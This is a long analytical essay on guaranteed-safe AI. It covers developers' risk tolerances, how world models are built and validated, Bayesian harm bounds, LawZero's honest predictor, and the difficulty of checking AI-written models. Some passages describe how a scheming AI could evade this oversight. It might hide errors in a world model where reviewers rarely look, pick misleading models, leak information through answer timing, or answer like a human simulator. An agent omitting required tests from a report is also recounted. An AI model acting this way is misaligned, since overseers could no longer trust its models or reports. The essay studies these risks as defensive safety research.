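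California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies. None paired a severity of harm with an acceptable probability, and none documented how the company had set its tolerance for risk. Several defined only the severity. xAI, for example, set it at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

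OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm. One, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the European and Californian rules, instead defines it as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The UK regulator also uses 50 deaths as its figure for industrial sites, but pairs it with a frequency. OpenAI says it estimates probabilities for most of its risk categories, but the framework does not specify what probability would be too high. OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a new tier of capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before deploying it.

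Anthropic has moved away from a fixed standard. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy named the measures needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't implement them in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer commits the company to reaching that level regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It now recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety, ideally with third parties judging whether it is adequate.

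Anthropic's worry about competition is reasonable, but measuring risk against competitors has a drawback. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies use different and shifting baselines, including their own previous model and their rivals' models. Each new model can then add only a little risk over the last while the total keeps growing. Aviation regulators also used a baseline, but they set it as a fixed number based on the past, so it doesn't rise when one manufacturer becomes careless.

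The lack of numerical limits is understandable, because AI risk is hard to quantify. Ziosi and colleagues point out that nobody has relevant historical data on humans losing control of AI, and *The Singapore Consensus* treats quantitative risk assessment for AI as an open research problem. A limit of one in a million is of little use to a company that can't distinguish that risk from one in a hundred. Guaranteed-safe AI would partly remove this difficulty, because its verifier produces a probability, at least relative to the world model.

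### Ways of choosing together

Dalrymple and colleagues would prefer that collective deliberation set the risk criteria, but they don't specify a procedure. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme treats how to do this as a separate research area.

Experts usually set the acceptable level of risk, as in aviation. They know the accident record and what engineers can achieve, and they can decide quickly. But knowing the crash rate doesn't qualify anyone to decide what rate is acceptable. Experts also tend to come from the industry they regulate, and AI companies currently set the limits for risks that fall mostly on other people.

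Another approach is to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already live with. Chauncey Starr did this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), and concluded that people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with similar benefits. But someone may take a dangerous job because there is no other, and a person who has never heard of a risk hasn't accepted it. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), and found that they considered the existing risks of many technologies too high. The same objection applies to the American and British nuclear limits, which also start from risks people were already running.

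Surveys avoid this problem, but people respond poorly to very large and very small numbers. In an American study from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A regulator probably couldn't learn from a survey whether the public wants a limit of one in a million or one in a billion.

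Deliberation gives people time to learn what the numbers mean. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that include members of the public, and the Sizewell inquiry shows that a long public argument can lead to a usable limit. But the process can be slow. Three years passed between the end of the inquiry's earlier hearings and the publication of guidelines, and an AI model can be obsolete within a year. A panel's organiser also chooses its members, its experts and the question it considers.

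Voting includes more people. If each voter has a preferred limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it, the median voter's choice beats every alternative in a majority vote. But a majority can choose a limit that gives it cheap electricity while the 10,000 people in the valley bear the flood risk. The median voter result also fails when people vote on severity, probability and population together, since majorities can then prefer limit A to B, B to C, and C to A.

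Bargaining takes into account how strongly people feel. Suppose that running the dam with AI is worth $10 million a year to the operator, and that the residents would need $4 million a year to accept the risk. John Nash's bargaining solution splits the $6 million surplus equally, so the operator pays the residents $7 million. This assumes that the residents can refuse. If the operator may go ahead without them, it has no reason to pay anything. Bargaining can't determine who has the right to refuse, just as a formula for harm can't determine its own baseline.

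None of these methods lets everyone who bears the risk take part in the decision. People in other countries have no vote where the developer is based, and people not yet born can't answer a survey or refuse a deal. Somebody could represent them, but they can't choose or dismiss their representative. A limit on individual risk that no benefit to others can override protects them more dependably. The UK regulator partly provides this protection by setting a stricter limit for the public than for workers, who are at least paid by the plant that endangers them.

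### Whether a number helps democratic control

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an explicit specification helps democratic oversight because outsiders can challenge it, and Stelling and colleagues make a similar case for explicit risk tolerances. A company without an explicit tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see what that level is or notice when it rises. Anthropic's change of policy supports both arguments. Because the earlier version was public, critics could see that the company had dropped a commitment, although publication didn't stop the company from dropping it.

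But a number can make a value judgment look like a technical result. Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. The figure "5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per action" looks like an engineering measurement, and few readers would guess that it depends on a British view of acceptable risk from chemical plants and a decision to count a million sites together. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure has the same weakness. However, airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so accident records can show whether their overall target is realistic, while there are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened.

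An explicit number still seems better than "sufficiently minimized", which involves the same value judgment and gives critics less to argue with. But critics also need to know how the number was derived. They can challenge the aviation limit because regulators published how they derived it, including the part they called arbitrary. An AI threshold would also need a published derivation that identifies the population, period and exponent as choices.

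A fixed threshold also gives developers an incentive to adjust the world model. If a system's calculated risk is twice the permitted level, its developer can make the system safer or revise the world model until the calculated risk falls by half. Revising the model is often easier, and the system passes verification either way.

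## How a world model is built and what makes its guarantee valid

To tell whether a revised world model is a correction or a trick, people have to judge whether it still describes the world. What they have to check depends on how the model was built.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, as they rank specifications and verifiers, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

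| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the design of the AI |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it finds published scientific models plausible |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
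| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they allow everything the basic laws of physics allow |
| 5 | Nothing, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, but for opposite reasons. A level 5 guarantee needs no assumptions about the surroundings because it holds in every possible world. It can cover a rule about when the thermostat turns the heater on, but hardly any outcome, because outcomes also depend on events in the surroundings, such as a house fire.

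One system can mix levels. Its designers might model the sensors rigorously and the people who use it much more loosely.

### Four ways to build a model

Engineers can write the whole model by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers. Because they supply every equation, they usually know what the model assumes and where it stops applying. They mainly have to check whether they left anything out, as the thermostat's modeller left out warm weather. Dalrymple and colleagues place handwritten models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous because their own definition of level 4 requires a proof that connects the model to physics, and engineers rarely produce one. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that human users, the world economy and sensitive ecosystems may be too complex to model entirely by hand.

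A language model can instead write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code that includes random draws. Running it many times shows how likely each outcome is. People supply a description of the system and, ideally, a programming language that experts can read. They then have to check the program's assumptions and test its predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. The result is at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Ammann opposes fully automating this work because a mistaken or scheming AI could then corrupt the model that is supposed to constrain it.

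In Bayesian inference, people supply data, many candidate theories and a prior, which is the plausibility of each theory before anyone looks at the data. A computer then raises the plausibility of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. Because the result is a distribution over theories, it can show high uncertainty in unfamiliar situations, where machine-learned models often give wrong answers with high confidence. Exact calculation is usually infeasible, so a neural network or a sampling method has to approximate it. People have to check that the approximation is close, that the data contain evidence about the relevant dangers, and that the candidates include the truth or something near it. Dalrymple and colleagues put this method at level 2, or level 4 if the model passes further checks.

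The most ambitious method derives the model from physics. People supply the laws and the measurements of the starting state. A computer can check a proof that each simpler model follows from a more detailed one, for example that a model of a fluid follows from a model of its molecules, which in turn follows from a model of atoms. Producing these proofs could take an immense amount of computation. People would still have to check the measurements and ensure that the system stays in conditions where the theories are known to be accurate. The laws of physics alone also leave many safety questions open. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells contain.

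### Imprecise but valid

A world model does not have to be exact. Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature is below 50 degrees. Suppose this is the air temperature inside a factory cabinet, where an AI sets the load on a computer chip that fails at 70 degrees. At the load the AI proposes, the chip runs at most 15 degrees hotter than the air, so according to the model the chip stays below 65 degrees, and the verifier approves. If the air is really 22 degrees all year, the guarantee is valid even though the model is very imprecise. But if the air reaches 60 degrees, the model is wrong, and the chip can reach 75 degrees and fail even though the proof contains no mistake.

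The reasoning has two steps:

1. Everything the real system can do is among the things the model allows.
2. Everything the model allows is safe.

Everything the real system can do is safe if the world model includes all of the system's possible behavior and everything the model allows is safe. A model that meets the first condition is a sound over-approximation. The verifier proves the second condition, and its proof assumes the first. Making the model vaguer makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder to prove, because there are more cases to prove safe.

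A pessimistic model can still be unsound. If a specification compares the AI's action with doing nothing, a model that exaggerates the danger of doing nothing makes the action look better than it is. A sound model has to include what would really happen whether the AI acts or does nothing.

A vague world model makes the verifier reject useful actions. If the AI requests a heavier load that heats the chip to as much as 25 degrees above the air temperature, and the model allows for air of up to 50 degrees, the verifier has to allow for a chip temperature of 75 degrees and rejects the request. With the air actually at 22 degrees, the chip would have reached at most 47.

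The same trade-off appears in a dispute about viruses. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a complete simulation of a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of simulated time in a single, unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that a guarantee needs much less, because a virus can't infect anyone if no pairing of a protein it encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells could let it in. One would have to check every such pair, but this involves modelling a patch of membrane only about 100 nanometres in radius.

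Ammann acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because a therapy may have to enter cells to work. Ammann's longer-term plan is a far bigger project than modeling a cell membrane. It involves developing an antibody for each suspicious protein and forbidding synthesis only where no antibody is possible.

The virus test is sound for only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which somebody uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a DNA sequence directly into human cells. A DNA synthesiser that relied on the test alone could make a sequence that is dangerous in this way. In a comment under Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes avoiding the biology by having the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The machine would then be easier to verify, but the board would have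 to make all the judgments about what is safe, and any new medicine would have to wait for its approval.

### Modelling people without predicting them

Nobody can write down exact probabilities for what a person will do next. A world model can instead use nondeterminism, which means listing the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe under every one of them.

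Suppose a self-driving car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian may wait, walk or run, and the probability of a collision must not exceed 10 in a million. With the car's current plan, that probability is zero if the pedestrian waits, 1 in a million if they walk, and 100 in a million if they run.

| What the model assumes about pedestrians | Highest probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% run, 49.9% walk and 50% wait | 0.6 in a million |
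| At most 1% run, and the rest may do either of the other things | 2 in a million |
| Any pedestrian may do any of the three | 100 in a million |

The first model uses ordinary probabilities. The second uses a set of probabilities, which is one way to represent Knightian uncertainty, and the verifier takes the worst case in the set. The third is purely nondeterministic. The car may carry on under the first two models but has to slow down under the third. If children learn that these cars always stop for them and 20% of pedestrians start to run, the risk rises to at least 20 in a million, and only the third guarantee remains valid.

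Even the third model leaves something out, since a pedestrian could jump in front of the car at the last moment. If the model allowed that, the verifier could never approve driving past anyone. Somebody therefore has to decide which human behaviour to ignore, and a model that ignores any possible behaviour is, strictly speaking, no longer sound. People would probably accept a model that covers nearly everything pedestrians do, but then the guarantee has to include the probability that a pedestrian does something the model leaves out.

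In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations of any kind are feasible. A vacuous over-approximation allows any outcome, so it is always sound but useless. The factory cabinet shows that his objection is too sweeping for simple machines, but it is hard to answer when the model has to cover people.

Another commenter asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology to guarantee that an AI doesn't manipulate its users. A third suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, *N*, and that a longer one could do anything to them. This fits a proposal in Ammann's post, which requires the AI to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit, so people could use the system up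 to *N* times. But nobody knows a safe value for *N*, the AI might convey extra information through how long it takes to answer, and few useful questions have a provably unique answer. Ammann accepts that guaranteed-safe AI is less suitable where the result depends on what individual people do and their differences don't average out.

### Bounding harm over many theories

A verifier can use the highest estimate of harm from many plausible theories, so people don't have to choose one sound model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of wise people who disagree, one of whom is right. Even if nobody knows which member is right, the committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as that member's.

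A theory here is a complete account of how the data arise, and each theory gives a probability that an action causes harm. The verifier must leave out absurd theories, or some theory would always predict disaster. It ranks them from most to least plausible, given the data, and keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose there are three:

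| Theory | Plausibility after seeing the data | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 30% |

With α = 0.2, only theory A remains and the estimated risk is 0.1%. With α = 0.05, theories A and B remain and the estimate is 1%. With α = 0.005, all three remain and the estimate is 30%. The average risk across the three theories, weighted by plausibility, is 0.48%.

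The main theorem specifies how small α has to be. Let *p* be the prior plausibility of the true theory, and δ the probability of error that people will tolerate. If α < δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is never below the true probability of harm for any action. This holds even if conditions change as the data come in. For example, if the true theory has a prior plausibility of 1 in 1,000 and people want 99% confidence, α must be below 1 in 100,000.

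A second result needs no α, but it assumes that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The verifier multiplies each theory's plausibility by the harm it predicts, and uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product. After enough data, this estimate is also at least as high as the true risk. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so it cannot tell us when to start trusting the system.

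Both results assume that the true theory is in a countable set of candidates and has a nonzero prior, that the calculations are exact, and that the data carry information about harm. If the true theory is not in the set, the data only favour the theories that fit them best, even when the observations are independent. A theory can fit past data well and still be wrong about an unprecedented danger.

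Choosing α safely is also difficult in practice, because it requires a lower bound on *p*, the prior plausibility of the true theory, and people don't know which theory is true. They can ensure that the true theory is included by admitting every possible computer program as a theory. But a typical prior halves the plausibility with each additional bit of length, so a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down would start at about 1 in 10³⁰¹. With α that small, the verifier has to consider extremely far-fetched theories. More data would eliminate those that predict the past badly, but not those that fit the past and predict disaster only in new situations. A broader set of theories therefore makes the guarantee more likely to be valid, but also makes the verifier less likely to permit anything.

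Bengio and colleagues observed such overcaution in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options whose payoffs it had to learn, and any payoff above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The true payoff rule was one of 1,024 candidate theories. Over 10,000 games, verifiers with α near zero rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, they rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the method did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

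One comparison in the simulation used a verifier that had access to the true theory. It still allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% risk, since 25 actions in a row at 10% risk each would cause an explosion 93% of the time. Even with a perfect world model, safety depends on people setting a low enough risk limit.

The method has an advantage when the records of harm may be unreliable. The theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the recording fails, and after that the data favour the wrong one. With a small enough α, the verifier's checks very probably still include both theories before the first failure. If tampering with the records is a harm under the true theory, the verifier can block the first attempt to tamper with them.

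### LawZero's honest predictor

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build what he calls a Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the Scientist AI as a system without goals or memory that estimates how probable statements are. It could act as a guardrail by rejecting another AI's actions when they are likely to cause harm.

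In July 2026, LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a formal safety case for the predictor. The predictor learns from data that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it treats human writing as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to imitate. Its training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. Trained this way, it should approach the Bayesian answer, which is the probability of each statement given the prior and the data.

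In the main theorem of the safety case, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the training objective equally well, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were 1 in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most 1 in a million. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that *C* is small because training doesn't reward such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system.

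The 2024 theorems assume that the calculation is right and protect against not knowing which theory is true, whereas the new theorem protects against a predictor with hidden goals. It measures danger by the Bayesian answer itself, and the paper says that whether this answer recognises the relevant hazards is a separate question. The theorem again requires the set of causal models to include a correct one, which the paper justifies on the grounds that the set covers anything a computer program can express.

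The new guardrail also averages over theories instead of using the most alarming plausible one. In the example above, it would estimate the risk at 0.48% and approve the action under a limit of 1%, even if theory C were true. The paper recommends safety margins where the predictor's approximation may be poor, but these margins don't help if the data support the wrong theory. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore presents the work as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee, and excludes honest mistakes from its scope.

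People would write less under this approach than under the others because they would not need equations for the world. They would instead have to judge the prior, the data and the rules for deciding what counts as an observed fact, which are harder to inspect than an equation for a room.

### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Dickson's first objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is at best a guarantee about a rough approximation of it. Ammann agrees that the guarantee concerns a model, but replies that it carries over to the world if the model is a sound over-approximation. Ammann is right about this, but the reply depends entirely on knowing that the model is sound, which Dickson doubts.

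Ammann's example of a useful approximation is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but adding three springs to the simulation was good enough. The approximation usually works, which is enough to win at table tennis. But Ammann notes that it has no certified error bound, and a guarantee requires knowing the largest possible error.

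Dickson's second objection is that nobody can measure the starting state in enough detail. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that only precise predictions need complete measurements, and that it is often enough to know a quantity will stay below some value. This reply also depends on soundness, because the real starting state has to be among those the model allows. For the thermostat, one thermometer can check that the room starts between 17 and 23 degrees, but nobody knows which few measurements would be enough for a human brain.

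The third objection is that success with software tells us little about physical systems. Companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars, and a proof that a car won't crash would be very valuable, yet no car comes with one. Ammann's main answer is that AI will make formal modelling take much less work. This is a forecast and doesn't assume that any existing model is sound. AI has since learned to write proofs millions of lines long, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs and argued that modelling and specification were harder. If modelling takes less work, people will also have more models to check. Ammann adds that securing software alone would be a major achievement, which is true even if Dickson is right about physical systems.

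Two other replies don't require a sound model. Making assumptions explicit is useful even when some are false, because critics can then find the false ones. A runtime monitor compares live observations with the model and triggers a fallback when they don't match. This can help when the model is unsound, but only if the monitor detects the problem in time.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for an adequate model to exist. But the AI only has to predict the events that affect its plan, while a safety model has to cover every harmful side effect. Even if an adequate model exists, people may not be able to recognise it.

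For some physical quantities, engineers can know that a bound holds without modelling the details. A 2-kilowatt heater adds at most 2,000 joules of heat to a room each second, however the furniture is arranged and whatever the AI does with the switch. Engineers must still check that nothing else heats the room, but they can list the likely sources and measure them. No comparable law limits what a message can persuade a person to do, so any value of *N* would be a guess.

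## Whether people can validate a world model that an AI has built

An engineer can write the model of a thermostat or a factory cabinet in an afternoon. An AI that manages supply chains or advises millions of people affects far more, and most proposals for modelling its surroundings leave much of the writing to another AI. That creates a dilemma for the whole approach:

1. People turn to guaranteed-safe AI because they can't reliably judge the outputs of very capable AI systems.
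2. To guarantee outcomes, a verifier needs a world model that covers everything relevant the system might affect.
3. For a very capable system, that model may be too large for people to write, so an AI has to write it.
4. The model is then an AI output too, and people have to judge it.

Validating an AI-written world model is therefore a form of output evaluation, which guaranteed-safe AI was supposed to replace.

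People can sometimes still write the model themselves if they keep it very coarse, such as a limit on how much heat a 2-kilowatt heater can add to a room. This is harder when a system deals with people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

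But the dilemma also assumes that people who can't judge an AI's actions can't judge its models either, and that isn't obvious.

### Judging a model compared with judging an action

A model stays the same while people examine it. Suppose five experts spend a year, about 9,000 hours in total, reviewing a model of an electrical grid. If an AI then takes 1,000 actions a day under that model, the review works out to about a minute and a half per action in the first year, and less each year the model stays in use. People couldn't review the actions themselves that thoroughly, because many have to happen within seconds.

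Reviewers can also divide a model among themselves, so that one specialist checks the transformers and another the power stations, although someone must still check how the parts interact. They can compare the model's predictions with measurements even if they don't understand how it produces them. A rival laboratory can build its own model and publish the differences, whereas it usually hears of an action only after the operator has carried it out.

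However, a world model can be enormous. One person would need about nine years to supervise a million-line model at the pace Zhang and colleagues supervised their AI's formal mathematics. The model may also use concepts that no human science has. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a post about a research contest, describes a gap between the understanding that machine learning and human scientific inquiry can build with similar computing power. If the best grid model relies on a quantity that has no name in engineering, reviewers can test its predictions but will struggle to tell whether it leaves anything out.

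Disasters are rare, so the data for checking a model are scarcest where safety matters most. An AI that wanted a flawed model to pass could also put the error where reviewers are least likely to look, which a human modeller making an honest mistake would not do. An error is easier to hide in a million-line model than in a single action, and it would help the AI every time the verifier used the model to approve something.

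### What agreement with data can establish

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true. They were writing about models that governments used for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste. They reserve "verification" for demonstrating truth, which is possible only in a closed system, where the description includes everything that matters. Mathematics is closed in this sense. Natural systems are open, because nobody can measure all the inputs and every measurement relies on further assumptions. A description of an open system is incomplete in the way an everyday promise is. Someone who promises to stay at home if it rains, and then leaves because of a death in the family, stated their intentions truthfully but left out an exception.

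A model that matches observations is confirmed, which makes it more probable but doesn't prove it. Different models can produce the same output, and errors can cancel out. For example, a model of a heated room might overstate both the heater's power and the heat lost through the walls, and still match the thermometer until somebody insulates the walls. Oreskes and colleagues also object to the common practice of tuning a model on half of the data and "verifying" it on the other half. The model usually fails the second step and needs more tuning, so the second half becomes part of the calibration. They cite a review of five studies that compared models' predictions with what happened later. None of the predictions were accurate, in several cases because the modellers had calibrated the models on records too short to show the full range of conditions.

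Some modellers think this standard is too strict. Rykiel (1996) describes a literature on ecological models in which some writers call validation essential, others call it impossible, and others say models can only be invalidated. Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "valid", which engineers often use to mean only that a model is good enough for a particular purpose.

The world model in guaranteed-safe AI doesn't have to be exactly true, as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system could do. Soundness is a claim about every possible case in an open system, so observations can refute it but can't prove it. People already accept this limit for aircraft, whose certification also relies on models that are supported by evidence but not proved. But many models fit the data equally well, and when an AI writes the model, it chooses which of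 them people see. This gives an untrustworthy AI a lot of freedom to pick a misleading one.

### A grid model with something missing

Suppose an AI writes a model of a regional electrical grid, and a verifier uses the model to approve the decisions of another AI that operates the grid. The grid runs at 60 hertz, and its frequency rises whenever power stations supply more power than customers use. Every 1,000 megawatts of demand lost at once raises the frequency by 0.3 hertz. The specification requires the frequency to stay below 60.6 hertz.

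The region has five data centres that use 500 megawatts each, and they all switch to their own batteries when the grid's voltage drops below 70% of normal. The AI left this rule out, so demand doesn't depend on voltage in its model. In the model, the worst sudden loss of demand happens when one data centre's cable fails, which raises the frequency to 60.15 hertz. In reality, a short circuit on a major line can lower the voltage at all five sites. They then disconnect together, demand falls by 2,500 megawatts, and the frequency reaches 60.75 hertz, which breaks the specification even though the proof is valid.

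This kind of detail matters in practice. In *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) simulated a data centre on a synthetic version of the Texas grid. After prolonged short circuits, the data centre did not start drawing power again until a five-second timer in its cooling system ran out, although the grid operator's rules allow only two seconds.

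Experts who check the model line by line will find each line accurate nearly all the time, because the data centres follow their normal schedules on almost every day. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) recommends testing AI-written models against circuit laws and equipment ratings, but these tests would not reveal that the model omits disconnections, because a grid whose data centres never disconnect breaks no law of physics. To find such an omission, somebody has to ask what the model leaves out.

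Reviewers seem to find it hard to notice what is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it, and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system asked whether there were others. The exact scores are uncertain because Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand and didn't measure false alarms, but one would expect deletions to be harder to find, since they leave nothing on the page that looks wrong.

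Omissions are easier to notice with a list of what should be included. An AI agent working for Kemabonta and colleagues left a set of required tests out of its first report on the detailed simulations. The humans, who had a predefined workflow to compare the report with, noticed. Before opening the AI's model, grid engineers could similarly list everything that might make demand fall suddenly. Grid operators already have rules for how large customers must behave during voltage dips, so the engineers would probably catch this omission, but they couldn't list a hazard they didn't know about.

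If the AI produces a range of models and assigns each a probability, people can check how much probability it gives to published scientific models, which is the test Dalrymple and colleagues attach to level 2 of their scale. The engineers could write a small model in which data centres disconnect at low voltage and look up the probability the AI assigns to it. If that probability is close to zero, they have found the omission.

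An answer of 2% would be harder to interpret. A verifier that averages over the range, like LawZero's guardrail, would give the disconnection so little weight that it might still approve a dangerous action. A verifier that uses the most alarming plausible model would not approve it, if 2% counts as plausible. The check also covers only theories that people already have. An AI that can guess which published models the reviewers will try can give those models plenty of credence and leave out something nobody has published.

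**Held-out prediction.** The engineers could hide the last year of measurements from the AI and see how well its model predicts them. The model would probably predict the year's 8,760 hours of demand very well, but so would a model that includes the disconnection rule, because the two differ only during a severe short circuit. If such faults come once in ten years on average, there is a 90% chance that the hidden year contains none. The engineers would need 30 years of data to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the data centres may be only three years old.

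They could instead put a data centre's power supply on a test bench and lower the voltage, which takes far less than 30 years. Being able to split a model into components helps here, because people can often test a component under conditions that the whole system has never been through. But they would run this test only if they already suspected that demand depends on voltage.

People could check a model by comparing it with one that a second team built independently. The second team might include the rule that the first left out. If somebody then simulated the same short circuit in both models, one would give a frequency of 60.15 hertz and the other 60.75, and the engineers would look for the reason. Kemabonta and colleagues used two kinds of simulator, a simpler one for the whole grid and more detailed ones for a small area. The detailed simulation showed equipment disconnecting because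 of a brief overvoltage, which the simpler simulator can't represent.

The same study also shows why such comparisons are difficult. For one short circuit, the voltage at the connection point fell to 14% of normal in the simpler simulator and to almost zero in the detailed ones, because the simulators represent the fault differently. They also differed in their networks, controls and starting conditions, so Kemabonta and colleagues don't treat the numbers as comparable. Models built in good faith can differ in so many places that reviewers miss a dangerous omission among the harmless differences. The verifier could require each action to be safe in both models, so that nobody has to explain every difference, but it would then reject more actions. Neither comparing the models nor requiring safety in both would catch an omission they share, which is more likely when related AIs write them.

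Software can search the model for a counterexample, which here means a situation in which the frequency passes 60.6 hertz. However long it runs, it will find none caused by data centres disconnecting, because in the model they never disconnect. This kind of search is good at exposing dangers, but only those the model includes.

A more promising approach is to search for consequences of the model that would surprise people. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that AI assistants generate such cases to help experts notice gaps. An assistant might show the engineers a short circuit that cuts the voltage to 20% of normal while all five data centres keep drawing 500 megawatts each. The omission now produces a visible, false prediction, and many engineers who would never have noticed the missing rule would see at once that the prediction is odd. But the model implies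 countless predictions, so the assistant has to pick a revealing one, and it may not do so if it shares the blind spot or the aims of the AI that built the model.

### Asking the AI what it left out

Even if the disconnection rule is missing from the engineers' list, the literature, the data and the rival model, the AI that wrote the world model may have learned it from the manuals for the data centres' power supplies, so people could try asking the AI.

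Getting an honest answer from an AI is difficult when people can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The predictor may then contain the information that something has gone wrong, even though its predicted pictures look fine.

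People could train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the predictor has inferred. But they can reward correct answers only when they know the truth themselves, and in those cases a direct translator, which reports what the predictor internally represents, does no better than a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would infer from the visible evidence. Their answers differ only when the evidence misleads people, which is when people need the reporter.

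In the grid example, the engineers ask whether anything could disconnect all the data centres at once. A direct translator answers yes, but a human simulator answers no, because that is what a competent engineer would conclude from reading the model. The two give the same answers to every question the engineers can check.

Researchers have tried to change the training so that it favours the translator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance in response to changes in the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick a different story each time from those that fit what people can see. Its answers would then vary more without being more truthful.

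Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find patterns related to truth in a model's internal activity without being given the correct answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained three families of models to keep secrets, and several techniques helped auditors uncover them. But those researchers had planted the secrets, so they could tell when an auditor had succeeded. Someone who asks the AI that built a grid model whether anything is missing, and is told that nothing is, can't tell whether the questioning failed or the grid model is complete. Asking is still worthwhile because the AI may name an omission that engineers can check, though they learn very little if it says there are none.

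### How well AI reviewers judge simulators

If world models grow too large for people to check, AI reviewers will do much of the work. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen language models as reviewers of a simulator that predicts how fast a computer cluster responds to requests. The researchers made flawed versions of the simulator by changing one calculation at a time. One version ignored that several data transfers share a network connection. The language models saw the flawed simulator's code and results, and had to pick the best of four designs.

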